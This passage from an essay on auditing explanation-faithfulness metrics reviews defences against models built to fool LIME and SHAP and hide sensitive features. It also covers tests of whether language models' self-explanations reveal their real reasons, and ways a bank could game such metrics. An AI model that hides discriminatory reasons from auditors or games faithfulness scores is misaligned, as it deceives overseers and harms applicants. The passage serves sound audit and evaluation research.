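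They tested this on data about reoffending, credit and local crime rates, with six honest models and ten deceptive ones across the two explanation methods. The table gives the gap in anomaly between altered and realistic cases:

| Explanation method | Honest models | Deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A suitable threshold flags every deceptive model without a false alarm. For SHAP, almost any threshold between 0 and 0.12 would work. For LIME, it has to fall between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer could find that range only because they already knew which models were deceptive. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

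Repairing the explanations worked well. In the worst case on the reoffending data, deception reduced the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31. The defence also needed little reference data, since detection hardly got worse with only 10% of the available cases. But collecting realistic cases and querying the model many times can be expensive. Carmichael and Scheirer also warn that a burst of queries could alert the auditee. They didn't test models that deceive only some of the time.

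*SHLIME*, by Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), is much simpler. It multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, on the theory that the two methods fail under different conditions. The result depends on how well the deceptive model can distinguish an explanation method's queries from real cases, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

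That may not be enough protection. The deceptive models in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests distinguished LIME's queries from real cases with 99% accuracy, and SHAP's with 71% to 85%. Accuracy and F1 aren't the same measure, but many of these models were probably beyond the point where SHLIME starts to fail. Chauhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test a model designed to deceive the combined method, or check how good the method's explanations are for models that aren't deceptive.

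If the two methods' values are multiplied, a model can hide a feature by hiding it from just one method, because a value near zero from that method brings the product near zero too. Two negative values also multiply to a positive one, so a feature that lowered an applicant's risk could appear to have raised it.

The third defence avoids altered inputs altogether. *Rule of Thumb*, by Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), works from decisions that the model has already made about real cases. It fits one formula to the whole dataset:

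estimated decision = F(starting guess + sum of f(feature) over the features we know)

F turns the total into a probability, and each f is a learned function of one feature's value. Training repeatedly hides random features so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from whichever features are available. A feature is important if learning its value should change our estimate a lot. The auditor sends the model no queries, so the model can't avoid this test by treating them differently, and any discrimination against real applicants appears in its decisions.

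Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments with deceptive credit and reoffending models. Rule of Thumb identified the sensitive feature as the most important one in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in no more than 5% of cases in all but one experiment. Rule of Thumb is also fast when there are many decisions to explain. On a dataset of court cases, its first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation.

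However, Rule of Thumb measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, not how the model would respond if the feature changed. Suppose a bank's model decides purely by postcode, and income closely follows postcode. Rule of Thumb would rate income as important, although raising an applicant's income would not change the decision.

The opposite error is also possible. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on it. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME both gave it some. Rawal and colleagues count Rule of Thumb's result as a success, because they wanted to learn about diabetes and age was uninformative. An auditor would want to know whether the model's output changed with age, and SHAP and LIME suggest that it did.

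Rule of Thumb also adds up separate effects for each feature, so it can't represent the "or" in the first bank's model any better than Shapley values can. And it needs a genuine record of past decisions. If the bank supplies that record, the auditor has to trust that it is complete and unaltered.

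## Do the same weaknesses appear when language models explain themselves?

A bank could also ask a language model to decide on an application and give its reasons in the same conversation. This self-explanation is ordinary text with no number for each feature, so an auditor can't add up attributions or delete the top 10% of features. But she can still change the application, run the model again, and compare the new decision with the reasons it gave before.

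*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in a language model's explanations of its own answers. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. It has causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the written reasoning, which requires the model to write its reasoning before answering (a "chain of thought"). Most of the tests below concern explanatory faithfulness, because a bank's model may decide first and write its reasons afterwards.

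### Insert a word, then look for it in the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues proposed the counterfactual test in 2023. It inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word mattered, so the new explanation should mention it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, a large open-weight model that was asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a teacher telling her students to be quiet, and the second described a teacher trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model answered "neither". Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer to "contradicts". The model's explanation mentioned the added word, so the explanation passed the test.

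In the other pair, the first sentence describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the second describes him as outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the second sentence didn't follow from the first. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave a 93.8% probability that it did follow. The model's only explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, so few readers would guess that "greyish" had mattered.

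For each insertion i, let Eᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Dᵢ is the size of the change in the model's probabilities, from 0 to 1 (half the sum of the absolute changes). The original test and its two correlational successors are:

counterfactual test (CT) = Σ EᵢIᵢ ÷ Σ Iᵢ

correlational counterfactual test (CCT) = correlation over i of ( Eᵢ , Dᵢ )

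phi-CCT = correlation over i of ( Eᵢ , Iᵢ )

CT is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. The other two also take into account the words that made little or no difference. Siegel and colleagues introduced phi-CCT because companies don't always release their models' probabilities.

### A perfect score for repeating the question

A model can get a perfect CT score by copying its whole input into every explanation. Each explanation then includes every inserted word that was influential, but the reader can't tell which words those were.

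Siegel and colleagues formalize this by calling a metric α-gameable if some model can score α, given unlimited test data, even though its mentions are statistically independent of what influenced its answers. To prove that CT is 1-gameable, they imagine a model that answers at random and repeats its input as its explanation. Every E is 1, so the average over the influential words is also 1.

In the correlational tests, no model can get a positive score in the long run unless its mentions carry some information about influence. If mentions and influence are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so their covariance is zero and the correlation approaches zero as the test data grow.

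This argument has a small gap. If a model copies its input every time, E never varies, so the correlation is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A model that left out words at random would score about zero, as the theorem requires. An auditor's software should treat an undefined score as a failure rather than skip the case.

The theorem also rules out only scores that need no information at all. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on these metrics could learn to list influential words without any reasoning, or to be faithful except where people would disapprove of the real reason. A lender's model could mention income and debt whenever they mattered but never nationality, and its score would barely fall if few of the insertions concerned nationality.

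### Long explanations and rare effects

The correlational tests have a different weakness, because inserting random words seldom changes an answer. On one of the three datasets, where the model must spot the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

Let T be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. Then:

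phi-CCT = √k × (T − F) ÷ √[ (Tk + F) × ((1 − T)k + 1 − F) ]

Suppose a model can write concise or detailed explanations, with these invented rates:

| | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned (T) | 50% | 90% |
| Other words mentioned (F) | 5% | 30% |
| phi-CCT if 1.4% of insertions are influential | **0.23** | 0.15 |
| phi-CCT if half of insertions are influential | 0.50 | **0.61** |

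The explanations in the last two rows are equally good, and only the mix of inserted words differs. Whoever chooses the insertions can therefore influence whether brief or detailed explanations score higher. Siegel and colleagues found the same effect in practice, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring higher on both correlational tests when they asked it to be concise.

Their remedy, F-AUROC, has the model write explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. It plots T against F for each length and measures the area under the outer edge of the points. An explainer that repeats the input scores 0.5, the lowest possible score, and a perfect explainer scores 1. The two styles in the table would together score about 0.85, however rare the influential words were.

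Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each dataset. Across models and prompts, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, and CT for only 9%. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Every metric rose with the model's accuracy on the task, and F-AUROC was the most closely related to it.

This doesn't establish that larger models report their reasoning more honestly. The tasks involve everyday common sense, so a capable model may reach its answer the way people would expect. Training it to write explanations that people like could then make its explanations faithful by coincidence, as Siegel and colleagues acknowledge.

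The test can also misjudge redundant reasons, such as missed payments and high debt at the first bank. If an application already shows high debt, adding missed payments changes nothing, so the correlational versions would penalise an explanation for mentioning missed payments.

### The same loophole in token attributions

Researchers also compute attributions for language models, scoring each token (a word or part of a word). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that two common metrics for these attributions favour methods that keep more of the text.

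The metrics are softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They don't keep or delete a fixed set of words, but use each word's attribution, between 0 and 1, as its probability of being kept (for sufficiency) or removed (for comprehensiveness). H is the distance between the model's original output probabilities and its probabilities for the altered text:

soft sufficiency = max(0, H(empty text) − H(text kept)) ÷ H(empty text)

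soft comprehensiveness = H(text left after removal) ÷ H(empty text)

An attribution that gives every word a 1 gets a perfect soft sufficiency score, much as copying the input gets a perfect CT score.

Less extreme attributions also benefit. On film reviews, with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words. Value Zeroing, which blanks out each token's internal representation to see what changes, kept only 8 words and scored lowest, at 0.032.

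Their correction raises every attribution s to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) ÷ m = π

For example, one method might score three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another might give them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The original metrics would keep 1.8 words for the first method and 1.26 for the second, but the corrected metrics give both methods the same score. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

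With the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on film reviews with both language models tested, Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing rose to first place with one and second with the other. But on corrected comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat at least two real methods with each model.

### What counts as a mention?

Siegel and colleagues count a word as mentioned if any form of it appears in the explanation, so "The building's colour is irrelevant" would count as disclosing the colour. A stricter judge would check whether the explanation gives the factor as a reason for the answer.

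Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, measured how much this choice matters. He used exam-style questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models switched to the hinted answer. Three automatic judges then decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

| Judge | Rated faithful |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
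| The same patterns, then a panel of three language models for the remaining cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The disagreement was largest for sycophancy hints, which test whether the model goes along with someone's suggestion. The patterns-plus-panel judge rated 97.3% of those cases faithful, and Claude rated 53.9% faithful. The patterns-plus-panel judge accepted 883 explanations that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 2 that the other judge rejected. Most of the disputed explanations mentioned the hint, and the judges differed over whether the explanation treated it as a reason.

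The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any judge is right. His rate also shares CT's weakness, because it covers only cases where the answer changed. A model that repeated every prompt would score very well with the text patterns.

### Can a reader predict the model's next answer?

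Another approach is to test whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's decisions in similar cases, as it should if the explanation describes how the model decides. Researchers call this simulatability. It avoids the question of what counts as a mention.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a predictor (another language model) a question, the tested model's answer, and a similar new question. The predictor guesses the model's answer to the new question, once with the explanation and once without it. Their metric is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

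normalised simulatability gain (NSG) = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Copying the input shouldn't raise the score, because the predictor has already seen it.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For six of the seven datasets, the new questions were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided the unnatural sentences that random insertions produce. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

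Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

A control experiment is more informative for an audit. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

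| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were better than other models' in every family, which suggests that they draw on information about the model that other models lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of a high NSG may therefore come from sensible reasoning about the question, so an auditor should check how much a model's own explanation adds to one from another model.

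Random variation also limits the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't show whether a self-explanation is faithful, because the same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for Qwen3-32B by asking it the same questions repeatedly. Even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

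### Fluent explanations that predict badly

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on language models that explain a different model. The models being explained play Crafter, an open-world survival game. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters.

For each explanation, an evaluator (also a language model) writes five predictions of what the player would do if someone changed the game in a particular way. The researchers make each change, run the player, and count the correct predictions. Another set of scores covers how well the text reads:

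| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of raw outputs from explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing the draft's claims on the player | **0.46** | 0.97 |

The explanations were almost perfectly fluent whether or not their predictions came true. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft hardly helped, but checking individual claims against the player's behavior did help. Some of that improvement may come from the checks being similar to the final test, since both involve changing the game and observing what the player does. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare the checked version with an unchecked one given the same number of extra runs. Each explanation determines its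 own test questions, so a cautious explanation may get easier ones.

General knowledge can inflate this kind of score. On familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools correctly predicted the direction of 74% of changes in the tested model's output, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did better than any method that consulted the tested model. When Kim and colleagues retrained each tested model without its most important feature, the language model's score fell to 68% according to their text, or 60% according to their table. NSG is less affected by this problem because its predictor has the same general knowledge with and without the explanation.

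### Which findings survive a change of metric?

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two metrics to the same self-explanations from four models. One averages three checks, including whether the model changes its answer when its explanation supports a different one. The other uses only a version of that check. The two metrics gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

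The headline figure sounds worse than it is, and it can't measure how deeply the two metrics disagree. Dhaini and colleagues turned the averaged metric into a yes-or-no verdict by passing only the top quarter of explanations. If the other metric passed half and the two were unrelated, they would conflict on half of the cases. If it passed three-quarters, they would conflict on at least half even if they ranked the explanations identically.

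Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, compared seven metrics on models whose knowledge they had edited, so they knew which of two explanations should be the faithful one. None of the metrics beat chance on every task and model. The counterfactual test scored the faithful explanation higher 0% of the time, probably because the two explanations always tied. The test gives only a yes-or-no score, and neither explanation was likely to mention a randomly inserted word.

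Some measures rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested a measure of how much a model's output changes without its chain of thought. The output changed less for the more faithful of two models, when it should have changed more.

Larger models explain themselves more faithfully in only some of the evidence. Siegel and colleagues found this benefit with all their metrics, while Mayne and colleagues found it in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families but not among the companies' proprietary models. They suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that extra size stops helping once a model is modestly capable. In Young's results, whether the larger model was more faithful depended on how faithfulness was judged. With Claude as judge, OLMo-3.1-32B led OLMo-3-7B by 81.0% to 56.9%, but with the panel, the smaller model led by 80.2% to 71.9%.

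The most robust finding is that faithfulness depends on the subject. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked whether models were consistent with their own explanations and found large differences between models and datasets. Mayne and colleagues used a different metric, NSG, and found an average of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. A bank therefore can't use a good score on medical questions as evidence that explanations of its loan decisions are faithful.

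Even a score on loan decisions could mislead if the model had a reason to hide something. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense tasks, and Mayne and colleagues used settings in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport. Their results may not hold for a model that benefits from concealing its reasons.

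## How can a metric be tested before an audit relies on it?

Manufacturers test breathalysers on gas with a known alcohol content. Faithfulness metrics are harder to test because researchers rarely have an explanation they know is correct. Researchers have therefore developed several indirect tests.

### Checking whether a metric is consistent

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which, like the work of Tomsett and colleagues, tests only a metric's reliability, not its validity. A reliable metric should give similar scores after a trivial change and clearly different ones after a destructive change.

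A trivial change, such as shifting each pixel by at most 0.001, is too small to alter the model's prediction. A destructive change adds enough noise to alter it. Hedström and colleagues also apply both kinds of change to the network's weights (its internal numbers). After each change, they produce new explanations and score them, then calculate four results between 0 and 1. MetaQuantus reports their average.

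The table shows the results for three metrics on ImageNet, averaged over changes to the images and to the weights. Pixel flipping is a deletion test. Sparseness measures how concentrated an attribution is, not how faithful it is. The "random numbers" column follows from the formulas and shows roughly the result for a metric that returns a random score regardless of the explanation.

| Result | Random numbers | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Sparseness |
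|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores similar after a trivial change | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Scores different after a destructive change | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Same ranking of three methods after a trivial change | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Lower score after a destructive change | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.46** | **0.48** | **0.70** | **0.64** |

Faithfulness correlation did barely better than random numbers would. After a change too small to affect the prediction, its ranking of three explanation methods was almost unrelated to its earlier ranking. An auditor should be reluctant to use it on a model like this one, at least with these settings.

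The top row reports the average p-value from a statistical test of whether the scores changed. That average is about 0.5 when the scores vary only at random, so a good metric and a useless one can get the same result.

Sparseness also scored much better than faithfulness correlation, so a metric can score well without measuring faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability doesn't imply validity.

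The bottom row has a different problem, because it rests on the assumption that explanations get worse when someone scrambles the model. An explanation can still describe a scrambled model accurately. Occlusion, for example, would have an infidelity of zero both before and after the scrambling when features are removed one at a time. The equal scores would be correct, but MetaQuantus would count them as a failure.

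### Making an explanation worse on purpose

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) test metrics in *F-Fidelity* on explanations whose order, ranked by faithfulness, they know in advance. They take an explanation from an established method and make five copies with increasing amounts of random noise, from 20% to 100%. More noise should make the explanation less faithful, so a good metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

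Ordinary removal tests often get this order wrong on images, partly because the model handles altered images poorly. Blanking a random 10% of the pixels reduced one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, from 73.2% to 41.8%. ROAR addresses this by retraining the model on altered images, but the pattern of missing pixels can then reveal the image's class.

For their own metric, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model on images with up to 10% of their pixels blanked at random. The blanked pixels don't depend on any explanation, so their positions can't reveal the class. After this training, the copy was still 73.0% accurate with 10% of the pixels missing.

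The metric then never removes more than the copy was trained to handle. Suppose an explanation highlights 300 of an image's 1,000 pixels. An ordinary test would remove all 300. F-Fidelity removes a random 100 of them, checks whether the copy still classifies the image correctly, and repeats this 50 times with a new random selection each time. The score is the average loss of accuracy.

The table shows how well four metrics recovered the known order on CIFAR-100 when they removed highlighted pixels. The signs are reversed from the published ones, so 1 means the correct order and −1 means its exact reverse.

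| Explanation before adding noise | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random masking without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest ones near the top. F-Fidelity was best or tied for best on all three explanations, but a result of 0.26 is weak for such an easy task. When the metrics instead removed the pixels outside the explanation, all four ranked the explanations perfectly. So whether a metric passes can depend on which half of the test somebody reports.

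On text, the ordinary removal test recovered the order perfectly or almost perfectly. Text classifiers lose little accuracy when a few words are missing, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler metric there. They suggest first masking parts of the input at random and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. An auditor with labelled examples could easily do this.

F-Fidelity's scores apply to a fine-tuned copy of the audited model, not to the model itself. The more pixels Zheng and colleagues masked during fine-tuning, the less often the copy's predictions matched the original's. On a boiler fault-detection dataset, fine-tuning raised one network's accuracy on complete inputs from 82.2% to 86.4%, so the copy must have classified some inputs differently. The auditor also needs the training data and a model she can train further, which a bank may not give her.

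The known order exists only if the original explanation was good, since adding noise to a useless one can't make it much worse. Telling a decent explanation from a noisy copy of it is also easier than choosing between two polished explanations, which is what an auditor usually has to do.

### Comparing real explanations with random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used a simpler comparison. They paired an explanation from an established method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with one that gave every word a random number. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the established method's explanation the better score:

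diagnosticity = pairs in which the real explanation scores better ÷ all pairs

They tested six metrics on three text datasets and two kinds of classifier, with 8,000 pairs for each combination. The table shows four of the metrics:

| Metric | Diagnosticity with BERT | Diagnosticity with a simpler network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
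| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The lowest-ranked metric scores far below 50% because ties count as failures. Removing a single word rarely changes the model's decision, so both explanations usually get the same score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and required little computation, and Chan and colleagues recommend always using them.

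Even so, comprehensiveness gave random numbers an equal or better score in almost a quarter of the pairs. Some of those results may be correct. Chan and colleagues assume that the established method's explanation is more faithful than the random one, and they prove that the measured diagnosticity is off by no more than the share of pairs in which this assumption is wrong. That share is unknown. A score of 76.7% would be mediocre if the share were close to zero but excellent if it were 20%, because a perfect metric would then score only 80%.

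The results also depend on the version of the metric. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) ran a similar test on normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which scored only 39.4% and 34.9%. Soft versions, like those that Huang and Chan later corrected, did better, with scores of 52.9% and 46.2%. However, the comparison with random numbers did not reveal that soft metrics favour methods that keep more of the text.

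### Building a model whose reasons are known

Researchers can also test a metric on cases designed to have a known correct explanation. One way is to create data in which only certain features carry information about the answer, as in the sixteen-feature dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to challenge ordinary removal tests. But this shows only which features a model should use. Hedström and colleagues point out that the model may have learned something else, so finding the true explanation requires complete knowledge of the model.

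*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) therefore used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions that anyone can read. The researchers used the trees to derive explanations they regard as perfectly faithful, then checked whether existing metrics gave those explanations perfect scores. In two experiments with public datasets of 52,000 images, even the best metric was 30% away from the expected value. They concluded that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

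This is a serious result, but the loan model has no single right attribution, even though it is as easy to read as any decision tree. Some of the 30% may come from metrics that test a different claim from the one in the "perfect" explanation.

Planted truth can also be too crude. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* criticises benchmarks that take a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every input, however much the inputs differ. Many benchmarks also check only whether an explanation puts the features in the right order with the right signs. An explanation would get the same score whether the model's weights for two features were 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature hardly matters in the latter case.

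Zaman and Srivastava planted false beliefs in language models, mostly through the prompt. In their example, two versions of a model both answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The first version has the planted belief that she is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer. "She is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first version's answer but not for the second's.

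Models don't always adopt the beliefs planted in them. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking questions, but less than half the time on analogies. A metric that fails on the analogies may therefore have been scored against incorrect labels.

Their results also show that a metric's performance can depend heavily on how it is scored. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. As a yes-or-no test, it scored the faithful explanation higher in only 0.8% of fact-checking cases. When it instead measured how far the model's confidence moved, the figure was 82.4%. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no scores might discard a useful metric because of ties between explanations.

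A metric that works on planted examples may still do worse on ordinary models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined this for circuits, which are explanations that identify parts inside a network instead of input features. One of its three metrics misranked circuits from pretrained models more often than circuits from a benchmark with planted answers. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to planting alone, because the two sets also differed in their tasks and in the explanations they compared, but it concludes that the benchmark did not reveal the full extent of the problem. An auditor who has tested a metric on a toy loan model therefore doesn't know how well it will work on the bank's real one.

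### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a well-known randomisation test in 2018. It replaces more and more of a network's weights with random values and checks whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same when the model has lost everything it learned, it can't reveal much about what the model learned.

Scrambling a model's weights to see whether an explanation changes tests explanations more than metrics, but it can also expose a bad metric. The edge detector in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment would fail this test because its map does not depend on the weights. A metric that ranks such a map near the top, as one of theirs did, is measuring something other than faithfulness.

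Two researchers could apply the randomisation test to the same explanation method and reach different verdicts, because the result depends on how they run the test. Hedström and colleagues cite four later papers that found confounding factors, which are influences on the result other than the quality of the explanation. One of these papers, by Binder and colleagues in 2022, criticises the common procedure of scrambling the network from the output layer downwards.

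The test is also easy to pass. The bank that signals its decisions by highlighting first names or surnames would pass, because scrambling the model would change its decisions and therefore the highlighted names.

### A high score for an empty explanation

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) combined several checks into a single Trust Score and tried it on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. The dataset had 83 features but only 253 records, and just three records belonged to the best of the four malnutrition classes.

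Their score gives equal weight to stability and fidelity. They test stability by adding noise to the input. To measure fidelity, they replace the k features with the highest attributions by their average values:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| ÷ |f(x)|

They average this over five values of k, from 3 to 82.

One of the models used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its AUC on the test data was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But for some cases in which the model was nearly certain, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, and the stability formula failed because it had to divide by zero.

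Ralinirina and colleagues fixed this by adding a tiny number to every attribution, which turns an empty explanation into one that gives all 83 features an equal share. If adding noise to the input leaves the explanation empty, the explanations before and after match exactly and get a perfect stability score. The combination of XGBoost and SHAP had a stability of 0.978, the highest of the six original combinations, and a Trust Score of 0.799, the third highest.

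The fidelity formula also conflicts with how Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it. They take a value near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. For the neural network explained by LIME, removing the top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, so the output moved by about 1.6% on average. They describe those features as genuinely important, but such a small change suggests that the features barely mattered.

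The last column of the table reverses the fidelity part so that it matches their description. It follows from the published results:

| Model and explanation method | Stability | Published Trust Score | Score with fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | **0.850** | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | **0.978** | 0.799 | **0.68** |
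| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.52 |

With the direction corrected, the combination with the empty explanations ranks first. One reason is its stability. The other is that XGBoost's output moved by about 38% whether 3 features or 82 were removed, so its fidelity is almost no guide to which features SHAP picked.

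Ralinirina and colleagues say that their framework detects uninformative explanations, and in a sense it did, because the calculation crashed. But after they repaired the calculation, an auditor could not have noticed the problem from the final score alone. She would have needed to see the score's two parts separately, along with a count of the empty explanations. The researchers do advise checking for overfitting first and treating the score with caution when a model is severely overfitted.

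### Accidents and adversaries

All of these tests look for accidental failures, using random noise, random explanations, scrambled weights or models that researchers built in good faith. A metric that passes is less likely to mislead an auditor by chance, but none of the tests alone shows that the metric would remain reliable if a bank tried to raise its own score. Hedström and colleagues call one part of MetaQuantus "adversary reactivity", but the adversary there is random noise.

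A metric can be recommended over others and still be gamed. In 2022, Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the best of six metrics. A year later, Hsia and colleagues used their wrapper to inflate scores on both.

BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, provides a closer comparison because the wrapper inflated scores there too. Zheng and colleagues found that an ordinary removal test, which resembles comprehensiveness but counts correct answers, ranked their noisy explanations correctly on this dataset. The classifiers were different, but the two findings are compatible because the removal test worked when the model processed altered texts like any other text, and the wrapper was built to process them differently.

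A failure rate that looks tolerable on average can let an adversary game a metric without changing the model, by generating many explanations and submitting the one that scores best. With BERT, comprehensiveness failed to favour the real explanation over a random one in about 23% of pairs. If a bank generated ten random explanations for a decision, and each had an independent 23% chance of matching or beating the honest one, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.77^10, or about 93%. The true figure is probably lower, because some honest explanations are hard to beat and so the attempts wouldn't be independent. But the bank can make as many attempts as it likes.

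The wrapper might well pass a consistency test too. Changing a few letters in a review wouldn't make it look like a fragment, so the inflated score would stay the same. Scrambling the weights would disrupt both the classifier and the program that recognises fragments, so the score would probably fall, as MetaQuantus requires. The auditor would then have good evidence that the metric was consistent, but the score still wouldn't show how the bank treats its applicants.

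## What would tamper resistance require of an audited metric?

Seth and Sankarapu want explanation metrics to be "tamper-proof", meaning that nobody can manipulate the result through the metric's settings. They work at Lexsi Labs, which researches explanation methods, and had already helped develop one, which *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2024) presents. Their employer therefore has a stake in how people score explanations, although the demand is reasonable.

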